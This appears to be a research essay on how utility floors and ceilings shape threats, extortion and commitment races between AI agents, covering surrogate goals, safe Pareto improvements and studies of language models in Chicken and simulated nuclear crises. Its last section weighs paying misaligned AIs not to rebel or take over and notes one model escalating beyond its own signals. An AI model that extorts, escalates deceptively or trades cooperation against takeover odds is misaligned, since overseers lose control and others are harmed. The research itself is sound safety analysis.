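A utility floor lowers the maximum a threat can extract. Threateners who notice this may stop making threats, or they may keep making them and carry out more of them, because a target with a floor refuses more often.

### Baumann's threat game

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threat as a game with two moves. First, the target gives in or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat.

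| What happens | Target's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The target gives in | −R | R |
| The target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat | −T | −C |
| The target refuses and the threatener lets it drop | 0 | 0 |

R is what the target loses by conceding, which corresponds to c. T is the threatened harm, which corresponds to u − m when the threat is to reduce the target to its floor. Baumann assumes that T is larger than R. If C is above zero and the target knows it, the threat is as empty as Alice's was in a single encounter. The target refuses however large T is, so a floor would make no difference.

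Baumann then supposes that only the threatener knows its payoff from carrying out the threat, which he calls θ. This could be positive if, for example, being ruthless now would frighten later targets. The threatener carries out the threat if θ is at least zero. The target can't see θ, so it gives in if

R < P(θ ≥ 0) × T.

P(θ ≥ 0) is the target's credence q1. For a target that expects to be safe if it complies, the condition is the same as before. A target can now refuse for good reasons and still suffer the harm.

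Suppose R is 1 and a floor cuts T from 100 to 5. (These numbers are illustrative, not Baumann's.) The credence at which the target gives in rises from 1% to 20%. A target with a credence of 10% would have given in without the floor, but now it refuses. If its credence is accurate, it suffers the harm one time in ten, whereas without the floor it never would.

### Fewer bluffs, more harm

Baumann's game starts after the threatener has made its threat, so it can't show whether a floor makes threats rarer. The following illustration adds an earlier move in which the threatener decides whether to threaten.

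Suppose 10% of potential threateners are serious (their θ is above zero) and the other 90% can only bluff. Each loses 0.1 by making a threat, and each demands 1. When T is 100, a credence of 10% is more than enough to make the target give in. All of them therefore make the threat, the target always gives in, and nobody carries out a threat.

When T is 5, the target needs a credence of at least 20% that a threat is serious before it should give in. If everyone still made threats, the target would refuse them all, and bluffers would stop making them. But if only serious threateners were left, the target should give in, which would bring the bluffers back. In equilibrium, there are four bluffers for every serious threatener, which keeps the target's credence at exactly 20%. The target gives in 10% of the time, which is just often enough for a bluffer to break even.

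| Largest possible loss, T | Credence needed | Potential threateners who make a threat | Encounters that end in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 9% |

A floor that leaves T at 20 changes nothing here. Higher floors make threats rarer, but only by driving away bluffers. Serious threateners still make threats, most of which the target now refuses. By its own standards, the target is better off with the floor, since its average loss falls from 1 to 0.5 when T is 5.

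The result assumes that the number of serious threateners is fixed. If they are serious because they want a reputation for ruthlessness, that reputation is less useful when most targets refuse. Floors might then reduce the number of serious threateners too, but one agent's floor would have little effect.

### Whether the threatener knows about the floor

Baumann points out that a threatener responds to what it believes about the target's utility function. Those beliefs may be wrong. If the threateners in the example think T is 100 when it is 5, they all make threats. The target refuses every one, and 10% of encounters end in harm instead of 9%.

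That difference is small because the serious threateners would have carried out their threats anyway. A hidden floor does more damage if threateners choose whether to be serious. Someone might irrevocably commit to carrying out a threat because they expect the target to give in. If they had known about the floor, they might not have committed. Threateners who don't know about the floor also have no reason to limit the harm to 5.

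Announcing a floor may not convince a threatener, because an agent without one would gain by claiming to have one. Behaviour is better evidence, but Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* notes that observers learn little about a goal that rarely affects what an agent does. They can tell that somebody values survival because they often see that person avoiding death. A floor as low as Armstrong's would give a threatener almost no evidence of this kind.

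Baumann hopes that advanced AI systems could solve this problem, since developers could make the systems' goals transparent. A threatener might also be able to simulate the target faithfully and see how it responds.

### Becoming more believable

A threatener who knows about the floor gains nothing by threatening something worse than the floor, but it can try to raise the target's credence in the threat. Suppose the threatener must spend 0.02 for each percentage point of credence. To extract a concession of 1, it has to spend 0.02 when T is 100 and 0.40 when T is 5, so extortion is less profitable with the floor but still worthwhile. When T is 2, it has to spend 1 and makes no profit.

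Asking for less wouldn't help this threatener, because halving the demand halves both the credence it needs and what it gains. With these costs, extortion is worthwhile whenever T is above 2, whatever the size of the demand.

A threatener can describe a worse harm without any effort, but it usually has to do something to become more believable. It might build the weapon, bind itself to use it, or punish somebody who refused earlier. These steps make it more likely that a refusal will end in harm. A floor could therefore replace extreme threats that the threatener doesn't mean with moderate ones that it is prepared to carry out.

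### When the threatener has bounds too

Giving every AI a bounded utility function would affect threateners as well as targets. A ceiling limits how much a threatener can gain from extortion, and a floor limits how much it can lose if the target or someone else retaliates. Which effect is larger depends on how well off the threatener already is.

Suppose a threatener's utility runs from 0 to 1 and is now v. A successful threat raises its utility to 1, and a failed one brings retaliation that lowers it to the floor of 0. If the threat succeeds with probability s, its expected utility is s, so the threatener should make it only if s is greater than v. A threatener at 0.9 needs more than a 90% chance of success, while one at 0.2 needs more than 20%. Both need better odds when the prize is smaller. If success would add only 0.05 to the threatener's utility, these thresholds rise to about 95%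 and 80%.

A threatener whose utility has no ceiling could justify a threat with a very small chance of success if the prize were large enough. If its utility has no floor, even a small chance of sufficiently terrible retaliation would deter it. With both bounds, a threatener is cautious near its ceiling and takes more risks as it nears its floor, because it then has less to lose and more to gain.

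An agent at its floor is especially dangerous. Carrying out a threat can't lower its utility, so its C is zero, and retaliation can't lower its utility either. It doesn't need to work at making its threats credible, because anyone who knows its situation can see that it has nothing to lose. A threatener who reduces a bounded target to its floor may therefore create another threatener.

### Harm that the AI ignores

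Designers who truncate an AI's utility function still care about harm below the floor. In the example with T at 5, the AI loses 0.5 on average, and so do the designers if threateners stop at the floor. But if threateners carry out the original threat and do 100 units of harm, the designers lose about 9 on average, compared with 1 without the floor. This floor is worthwhile for the designers only if carried-out threats do less than about 10.6 units of harm on average.

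Armstrong expected threateners to stop at the floor, but a threatener might have reason to do as much harm as it can if it wants to impress other targets, which have no floor. The AI with the floor wouldn't pay anything to reduce the harm from 100 units to 5, because its utility would be the same either way.

The threatener could also ignore the AI and threaten the designers, who do care about the other 95 units. If they can overrule the AI or have money of their own, the floor doesn't protect them.

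### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to accept that threats will happen and try to make them harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann's 2017 post was the first public description of it, and Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business owner, Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. A rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the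 agent refuses and the rival burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

Floors are best at reducing concessions, which surrogate goals don't do. In the example where T was 100 and the target always conceded 1, it would still concede 1 with a surrogate goal. A surrogate goal helps when the target refuses. A target with 10% credence that the threat will be carried out refuses a demand for 20 and suffers 100 units of harm one time in ten. If the threatener threatens a surrogate goal, nothing the target's designers value is harmed. With a floor at 5, the real harm is between 5 and 100, depending on where the threatener stops.

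Baumann wants surrogate goals to be "threatener-neutral", meaning that they make threats neither more nor less attractive. He calls a change that makes threats less attractive "threatener-hostile", and a floor fits this description. He worries that threateners might punish agents for hostile changes by targeting something the agents really value. He doesn't consider this decisive, but suggests adopting a surrogate goal before any hostile change, so that threateners target that goal instead.

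The goal also has to be irrelevant when nobody is making threats. Baumann's example is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. He prefers a version in which larger spheres are worse, without limit, because a threatener who wants a more serious threat can then threaten to create a bigger sphere instead of also threatening the original goal.

A floor under the agent's total utility would also remove the reason to add a second threat, once the sphere was bad enough to bring the agent to its floor. But if the threatener made the sphere, an agent with a flat floor could stop caring about everything else, even though nothing of value had been lost.

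Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal might not keep it. Once the agent cares about platinum spheres, for example, it has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to remove the first one. Baumann replied that the agent could commit to keeping its new values. An agent that chooses the best overall policy in advance might not need to change its values, and could instead respond to threats as if it had.

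### Costs and tests of surrogate goals

Private information makes it hard for a surrogate goal to be exactly neutral. The threatener may know that the original goal is easier for it to attack, in which case it will ignore the surrogate. The target can make the surrogate easier to attack, but this strengthens the threatener's bargaining position.

Baumann models this trade-off by giving the threatener a private payoff for attacking each goal. Both payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, and μ is how much higher the average payoff is for attacking the surrogate. The table applies his formulas to a threat of 100 units of harm that both sides treat as fully credible, with a 1% chance that the threatener carries it out.

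| μ | Chance that the threatener picks the surrogate | Average harm avoided | Average bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.98 | 1.50 |

Here the target does better with μ at 0 than at 1, and by 2 it loses more from the surrogate goal than it gains. If the threatened harm were 1,000, every figure in the third column would be ten times as large, and μ at 3 would be the best of the four values. Surrogate goals therefore look most useful against the worst threats.

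Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat surrogate threats like ordinary ones. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate threat to burn money, and compared how often a model gave in to each. Asking the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better. So did a three-step method in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and responds to the translation without seeing the original.

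The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The tests used older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and allowed them only to give in or refuse. They also covered only the target's behavior, not whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it.

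### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalise surrogate goals to safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), changes that are Pareto improvements no matter how the original conflict would have turned out.

In the main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each sends a representative with an army to either demand it or hold back. If both representatives demand it, the countries fight a war and get −3 each. If only one does, that representative's country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, the countries get 1 each. The countries don't know what their representatives will decide.

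The two countries can agree to leave their armies at home and tell their representatives to treat clashing demands as if they meant war. The representatives then face a game with the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both representatives demand the desert, there is no war and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. Nothing else changes, so both countries can accept the plan without agreeing on how likely a war was.

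This relies on two assumptions. The first is that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't affect their choices. The second is that they play two games in the same way if rescaling each player's utilities turns one game into the other. Truncation isn't a rescaling, because it changes how outcomes compare with each other. If one country told its representative that nothing could be worse than −1, war would become less frightening compared with the other outcomes, and the representative might make bolder demands.

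*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) finds more SPIs by letting players pay each other. In its version of Chicken, both players get −9 if they both dare and 3 if they both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The players can instead play a symbolic copy of the game and commit to actions and payments that depend on the result. This moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so −9 becomes −2 and 1 becomes 3. In randomly generated games, allowing payments made SPIs considerably more common.

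One objection is that agents will demand more once conflict is less harmful to them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda on SPIs compares this to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when insured. One remedy is for each agent to use an SPI only if the other would make the same demands either way. This may not be enough, because an agent might demand 60% from everyone instead of 50% if it expects most of them to use SPIs. The agenda leaves open whether agents also need to rule this out.

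The two sides may also disagree about which SPI to use, since some favour one side more than the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge this difficulty but note that an agent can often benefit even from agreeing to the SPI the other side prefers. In the desert example, a country gains a lot by avoiding war, even on the other country's terms.

Oesterheld himself has also objected that beating the default isn't enough to justify a strategy, since a target might do even better with a quite different one, such as refusing all threats. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) responds with a method called renegotiation, which can be added to a wide range of strategies. The agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if this leads to conflict, they switch to a less destructive outcome that both prefer.

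The Center's agenda describes two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but if they fail to agree, they fight for control without the device. Under certain assumptions about what the agents believe and can verify, each prefers a form of renegotiation that leaves it no worse off than if it had fully conceded. Like a utility floor, this limits an agent's losses from conflict, but it does so by limiting the actual damage rather than how much the agent cares about it.

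## Do utility bounds make commitment races more or less likely?

Two AI systems that want the same resource can each threaten the other, which gives each a reason to commit first. A utility floor can leave an agent with less to lose from a fight, which makes it harder to intimidate but also gives it less reason to avoid starting one.

### The race to commit

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers consequentialists, meaning agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. They don't care how their present options came about, even if someone's past bullying is responsible. They are bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, but also cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does. In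 Chicken, for example, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins.

An agent commits "first" if it commits before learning what the other has committed to, even if the other committed earlier in time. An AI that works out another's commitments by studying or simulating it is in the same position as a driver in a game of chicken who sees the other driver's steering wheel fly out of the window. An AI therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought much about the other AI, but it is then more likely to choose badly.

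Commitments can clash when two agents make them without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other applies the same test with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war. The disagreement behind such a war could be small. When the CARA agent divided $1,000 with a risk-neutral partner, the two solutions differed by only $43.

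The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simpler example in its 2026 agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so. Each AI could instead make a demand that it drops if it discovers an incompatible commitment, but being willing to back down invites others to make high demands, so both may prefer commitments they can't revoke.

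People rarely get into fights like this, but *The Commitment Races problem* gives several reasons why AIs might. An AI could bind itself by changing its own code, and it might convince others that it had done so more easily than a person could. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against or have little reason to protect a reputation. Kokotajlo holds these claims weakly, and he doesn't consider disastrous commitments the default outcome.

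### Chicken with bounded utilities

Suppose each AI can commit to a high demand or stay flexible. If both stay flexible, they share the resource and each has a utility of 0. If only one commits, it gains V, and the other yields and loses L. If both commit, they fight and each loses K, which is larger than L.

Let p be an AI's credence that the other has committed. Committing has an expected utility of (1 − p)V − pK, while staying flexible has an expected utility of −pL. Committing is therefore better when

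p < V/(V + K − L).

The cut-off depends on the ratio of the gain from winning to K − L, the extra loss from fighting instead of yielding. The table starts with an AI that gains 1 by winning, loses 1 by yielding and loses 100 by fighting.

| Utilities | V | L | K | The AI commits if its credence is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounds | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Floor at −10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Ceiling at 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 0.1% |
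| Floor at −10 and ceiling at 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Everything divided by 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
| Floor at −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The floor at −10 makes the AI ten times as tolerant of the risk of a fight, and the ceiling makes it about a tenth as tolerant. These effects almost cancel out, but only because of where the bounds are. With a floor at −10 and a ceiling at 0.5, the cut-off would be 5.3%, and with a floor at −50 and a ceiling at 0.1, it would be 0.2%. So we can't tell whether an AI will be more or less eager to commit just from knowing that it has both bounds. Rescaling all the utilities, such as dividing them by 10, has no effect.

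With a floor at −1, fighting is no worse for the AI than yielding, so nobody can intimidate it. But it gains by committing if there is any chance that the other AI is flexible. If both AIs have this floor, they will probably fight.

The Center's example works the same way. Suppose each AI's utility equals its percentage share, the AIs split the resource evenly if neither commits, and a fight destroys all of it. Demanding 60% then makes sense for an AI if its credence that the other has done the same is below 20%. If the AI treats any share below 30% as equal to 30%, the cut-off rises to 50%. If it instead treats any share above 52% as equal to 52%, the cut-off falls to 4.8%. An AI with a ceiling at 50% or lower gains nothing by demanding 60%, so two such AIs could share the resource without a race.

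A smoothly curved utility function also discourages commitment. If the AI has CARA utility and values a share of s percent at 1 − e^(−0.05s), it commits only if its credence that the other side commits is below 3.6%. Increasing its share from 50% to 60% is worth much less to it than the 40% it would lose by fighting instead of yielding. The curvature that made the CARA agent easy to extort therefore also makes it bargain less aggressively.

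The effect of a floor depends on how bad the conflict would be. With a floor as low as Armstrong's, an ordinary conflict between AIs might leave the AI's utility above the floor, and the cut-off would then stay the same. Such a floor makes the AI bolder only about the most destructive conflicts, which are the ones its designers most want it to avoid.

### When both agents have floors, or only one

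The cut-off shows when an AI would commit, but whether a fight follows also depends on the other AI. Suppose two AIs each think there is a 5% chance that the other has committed. Without bounds, their cut-off is 1%, so both stay flexible and share the resource. With floors at −10, their cut-off is 10%, so both commit and are certain to fight, although each put the chance of a fight at only 5%.

If only one of the two AIs has the floor, it commits, the other stays flexible, and the AI with the floor wins without a fight. A developer might therefore want to give its AI a floor as a bargaining advantage. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts changes to an agent's values as commitments, so adding a floor could itself be a move in a commitment race. In this example, the two developers are also playing Chicken. Either one gains by adding a floor if the other doesn't, but if both add one, their AIs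 fight.

AIs that knew about each other's floors wouldn't keep their credences at 5%. If each expected the other to commit, each would stay flexible, but then committing would become attractive again. Game theory's usual answer is a mixed equilibrium, in which each AI commits at random, with the probability that makes the other indifferent between committing and staying flexible. When the AIs have the same payoffs, this probability equals the cut-off. Without bounds, each AI commits 1% of the time, and they fight in one encounter out of 10,000. Floors at −10 raise these rates to 10% and one encounter out of 100.

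Each AI's average loss in this equilibrium rises from 0.01 to 0.1, even though the floor lowers the utility lost in each fight. In the one-sided example with bluffers, a floor halved the target's average loss. That floor affected only how the target responded to threats, and it deterred some threateners. In Chicken, a floor also affects how willing an agent is to make demands.

The mixed equilibrium is a weak guide to what would happen, especially if only one AI has a floor. Each AI's probability of committing has to keep its opponent indifferent, so it depends on the opponent's payoffs. If only the first AI has a floor at −10, it still commits 1% of the time, but the second commits 10% of the time instead of 1%. It seems more plausible that the first AI would commit and the second, knowing this, would yield, which is also an equilibrium and never leads to a fight.

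Nothing pushes an indifferent agent towards exactly the right probability, either. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated Chicken with learning agents and players that already knew the payoffs. In one-off games, most pairs settled on one player giving way to the other. In repeated games, some pairs mixed their actions roughly 80:20 or 60:40, although the mixed equilibrium was 90:10. The players that knew the payoffs did well against learning agents, which had to adapt to their inflexible play, but they repeatedly crashed when they played each other. The simulations were small, their results varied between runs, and some players followed a model of human decision-making instead of maximising expected utility.

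Whether an AI commits also depends on its present utility. Consider an AI whose utility runs from 0 to 1. Winning would raise its utility to 1, fighting would reduce it to 0, and yielding would lower it by 0.05. At a present utility of 0.9, the AI commits if it thinks the chance that the other AI will also commit is below 10.5%. The cut-off is 53% at a utility of 0.5 and 95% at 0.1. Two AIs with both bounds therefore have good reason to be careful with each other when their present utility is high, but may race when it is low, even if a fight is likely.

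### Refusing unfair demands

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races only happen between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. He uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the proposer demands $6 and Yudkowsky thinks $5 would be fair. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so asking for $5 would have been better.

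This costs him less than refusing every unfair demand, because he still gets $4 most of the time. He would accept a demand for $9 slightly less than five times out of nine. His probability of accepting depends only on the demand, not on whether the other player committed to it beforehand. A player who can foresee this gains nothing by committing first.

The same idea works in Chicken. If an agent responds to a committed opponent by refusing with probability r, the opponent's average payoff is (1 − r)V − rK. This is negative when

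r > V/(V + K),

where V and K are the opponent's gain from winning and loss from fighting. With V at 1 and K at 100, the agent has to refuse slightly more than 1% of the time. If the opponent has a floor at −10, the agent has to refuse slightly more than 9% of the time, because fights deter the opponent less. A ceiling on the opponent's utility at 0.1 would bring this back to about 1%.

The next table shows what this policy costs the agent if the opponent commits anyway. Yielding every time would cost it 1.

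| Who has a floor at −10? | How often the agent must refuse | The agent's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| The agent | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| The opponent | 9.1% | 10.0 |
| Both | 9.1% | 1.8 |

A utility floor reduces how much an agent loses by refusing. If its opponent has a floor, the agent has to refuse more often, and without a floor of its own, it loses a lot of utility from those extra refusals.

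Yudkowsky's policy works best if opponents choose their demands in response to it. An opponent might instead reason that paying attention to other agents' policies would weaken its bargaining power. It might then commit to a high demand without looking at them, hoping that most agents will give in. The policy can't deter a demand already made without knowledge of it, and refusing then only makes a fight more likely. The opponent's commitment may still have been a good gamble given what it believed at the time.

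The two sides may also disagree about what is fair. If one player sincerely thinks it deserves $5.50 of the $10 and the other thinks $5 is fair, they will end up with nothing about 9% of the time. They could fail less often by adjusting their ideas of fairness after each refusal, but then a stubborn player could exploit a more accommodating one.

Another difficulty is that the right probability of refusing depends on the opponent's payoffs, which the opponent may misrepresent. An agent that thinks its opponent would lose 100 in a fight will refuse about 1% of the time. If the opponent's floor is actually −10, the opponent still gains about 0.89 on average by making a demand, nearly as much as if the agent always yielded.

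Agents that follow Yudkowsky's policy sometimes refuse when yielding would have better consequences from that point on, so they aren't consequentialists in Kokotajlo's sense. Even if ideally rational agents would all adopt such a policy, the AIs that developers build might not. It is also unclear how to turn a rule for dividing $10 into a general decision theory for situations with many agents and no obvious fair division.

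### What a refusal policy costs

An agent could also adopt a simpler policy of never giving in to threats. This removes the usual reason to threaten it, but it will still face some threats. For example, some threateners may commit before they learn about the policy, and others may want to do harm anyway.

Suppose an agent that gives in to threats meets one in half of its encounters and loses 1 each time, for an average loss of 0.5. An agent that refuses meets threats in only 2% of its encounters, but every threatener follows through. If each does 100 units of harm, the average loss from refusing is 2, so giving in would be better. A floor that limits the loss to 10 reduces the average loss from refusing to 0.2, which is less than the loss from giving in.

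In general, let t be the share of encounters in which an agent that pays meets a threat, and let f be the share in which an agent that refuses suffers one. The refusal policy is better when

f(u − m) < tc.

In the example, this means f has to be below 5%. A floor limits the policy's average loss to f(u − m), however extreme the threats are. Without one, a refusal could lose any amount of utility, so even a tiny f could make the policy a mistake.

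Even with the floor, an agent that is certain a threat is real would rather lose 1 by conceding than 10 by refusing, so it still needs some way to bind itself to refuse, preferably before the threatener commits. The temptation to concede would disappear only if the floor were so high that the threatened loss was no larger than the loss from conceding. Designers who care about harm below the floor also still lose an average of 2 if threateners carry out the full 100 units of harm.

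### Recent models of AI bargaining

Much recent work is on finding commitments that lead to cooperation rather than races. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". It gives the example of an AI that becomes more trustworthy by committing to erase private information, but warns that commitments could also enable extortion and brinkmanship.

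One possibility is for agents to make conditional commitments. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can be stable if each agent commits to cooperate on the condition that the other makes the same commitment. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that this requires agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Conditional commitments also help less in a commitment race, because agents dividing a resource disagree about which peaceful division to choose, while both agents in a prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

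*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) separates the period before two AIs know each other's commitments from the bargaining that follows. Each AI eventually commits to a program, which is a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove that the other program would accept this, and otherwise accept no less than half. Before the AIs know each other's programs, each can commit to some features of its own, spend time preparing, or open and close channels for learning about the other's commitments.

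An AI might deliberately avoid learning what another agent has committed to. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. In the meantime, Bob might commit to a high demand to influence her. He has less reason to do this if she blocks information about his commitments. But Bob might do the same, and the two could then lock in incompatible demands.

Utility bounds affect how attractive this ignorance is. Suppose Alice demands more from anyone who looks at her commitments before making their own, so Bob will have to yield if he looks. Committing without looking is better for him if his credence that Alice has committed is below (V + L)/(V + K). With the payoffs from the Chicken example, this cut-off is 2.0% without bounds and 18% with a floor at −10. Adding a ceiling at 0.1 lowers it only to 11%, so the bounds no longer cancel out, because the ceiling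 makes winning less attractive to Bob but he still wants to avoid yielding.

DiGiovanni's model doesn't require the AIs to reach an equilibrium, maximise expected utility, or have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments, so it suits a race in which agents may choose not to learn what the others are doing. But it assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that only two AIs interact at a time, so it leaves out reputation, which might discourage bullying.

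*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence, proposes a way to make clashes between commitments less destructive. Each AI commits to a share of a pie before it sees what the other has chosen. If their demands add up to slightly more than the whole pie, each destroys only part of the other's share. Suppose both demand 51%. Each limits the other to 49% and destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they lose 6% of the pie between them instead of all of it.

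Both AIs lose much more when their demands overlap more. If one AI demands 70% and the other demands 51%, and both follow the same rule, the first ends up with 28% and the second with 9%. The first AI would have done far better by demanding 51%. But this deterrent depends on the AI caring about every further loss. If it treated any share below 45% as equal to 45%, it would lose only two points of utility by demanding 70% instead of 51%, and it would gain much more if the other AI was willing to yield.

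The post originally argued that AIs have plenty of time to choose sensible commitments, as long as they don't simulate each other first. A later note warns that this argument may have a fatal flaw. An AI that otherwise refuses to yield might make an exception for opponents that committed before they could learn of it, since yielding to them wouldn't encourage others to commit. If enough AIs reasoned this way, committing blindly to a high demand could be the winning strategy.

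A safe Pareto improvement can make a fight less destructive without encouraging commitment. In the version of Chicken that Sauerberg and Oesterheld use, the payments that make a crash less harmful leave the cut-off at 17%, whereas a floor that reduced the harm by the same amount would raise the cut-off to 40%.

### How language models play Chicken

Researchers haven't used AIs with known utility functions to test these predictions about bounds, but they have tested how language models behave when a clash would be harmful. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), both models cooperated in 77% of the Chicken scenarios. Even models that often defected in the prisoner's dilemma seemed to hold back when mutual defection would be catastrophic. This matches the Chicken calculation for agents that care how bad a crash is, and it suggests that making such models indifferent to the worst outcomes could remove a useful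 restraint.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. In a group of games that included Chicken and a higher-stakes version, 20 models took the risky option less than 9% of the time. In bargaining games between models, average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the amount available, so two typical demands would rarely add up to more than the total. Models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less when bargaining.

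The models looked less cautious in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which put them in charge of simulated nuclear crises. They reasoned explicitly about commitment in 62% to 85% of games, depending on the model. Claude did what it had signalled 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but at middle levels of escalation it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time. An opponent that relied on those signals would underestimate how far Claude would go, the kind of mistake that leads both sides in Chicken to stand firm.

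It is unclear how well any of this predicts how later systems will behave. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% across several generations of OpenAI's small models but rose from 8% to 57% in Google's. Models also don't always treat payoffs as utilities. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Mistral Large became more likely to defect in a prisoner's dilemma as the payoffs grew, although multiplying every payoff by the same positive number shouldn't affect an agent that maximises expected utility.

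## How would AIs trained to have bounded utility respond to threats?

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, which the research organisation Forethought published in June 2026, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that developers should give AIs a utility function with a ceiling. They recommend CARA, the function that made agents so easy to extort in earlier sections. Their aim is to make it affordable to pay misaligned AIs not to rebel, rather than to protect AIs from extortion. One critic of the proposal pointed out that an AI that responds strongly to small payments might also respond strongly to threats.

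### Paying AIs not to rebel

A misaligned AI has goals its developers didn't intend. Thornley and MacAskill imagine one that wants to make paperclips. If it starts making them openly, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by trying to take over. A wage it can spend on paperclips would give it something to lose. But if the AI is risk-neutral and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, the developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to dissuade it.

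A CARA AI is far cheaper. Suppose α is 0.01, as in the earlier examples. Rebelling has a 50% chance of bringing it practically unlimited wealth and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. If it cooperates, the developers promise it x dollars, and it has a credence of 51% that they will pay. Unlimited wealth has a utility of 1, so rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5, and the AI cooperates if

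0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

A payment of about $394 is enough. This is the present value of all the AI's future wages, which would be about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future money at 10% a year. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times more, partly as a safety margin and partly because AIs may deserve it.

The AI doesn't need to be this risk-averse. If α were 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the necessary payment would be about $3.94 million, which might still be worth paying if the AI is very capable. But no payment is enough if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than the developers are to pay. Thornley and MacAskill therefore don't expect their proposal to restrain an AI that is almost certain it would win.

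They prefer CARA to other kinds of risk aversion partly because it puts a ceiling on utility. Without a ceiling, some prize would always be large enough to make the AI rebel. A CARA agent's choices between gambles also don't depend on its other wealth, as long as that wealth is safe. So the AI wouldn't take more risks as it got richer, and its trainers could work out which choices to reward without knowing how rich it thought it was.

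### Can outsiders offer more?

If developers can buy an AI's cooperation for a few hundred dollars, a hostile government or another AI might try to outbid them. Thornley and MacAskill reply that a risk-averse AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about how large it is. If the AI is 51% confident that its developers will pay it $394, and at most 50% confident that an outsider will pay it anything, it stays loyal even if the outsider offers the whole universe.

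The AI would probably trust its developers more than outsiders. Developers can make public commitments and build a record of keeping them, while a message from an outsider might be a trick or a test. But developers also control almost everything an AI sees, and people will probably make AIs a lot of fake offers, so the AI may not trust its developers very much either.

Developers, like outsiders, can't make up for an AI's lack of trust by offering more money. Suppose the developers offer $3,940 instead of $394, but the AI's credence that they will pay is still 51%. If the AI's credence that an outsider will pay is 52%, the outsider could win it over by offering slightly more than $395.

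A ceiling on an AI's utility limits what an outsider can achieve by promising it more, but how much the outsider can threaten to take away depends on whether the AI's utility also has a floor.

### Does the AI have a floor?

A CARA AI that values its own wealth has a utility floor only if that wealth can't fall below zero. With a debt of $2,000, its utility would be about −485 million. This could matter in practice, because one of the training methods that Thornley and MacAskill propose sometimes fines the AI instead of paying it.

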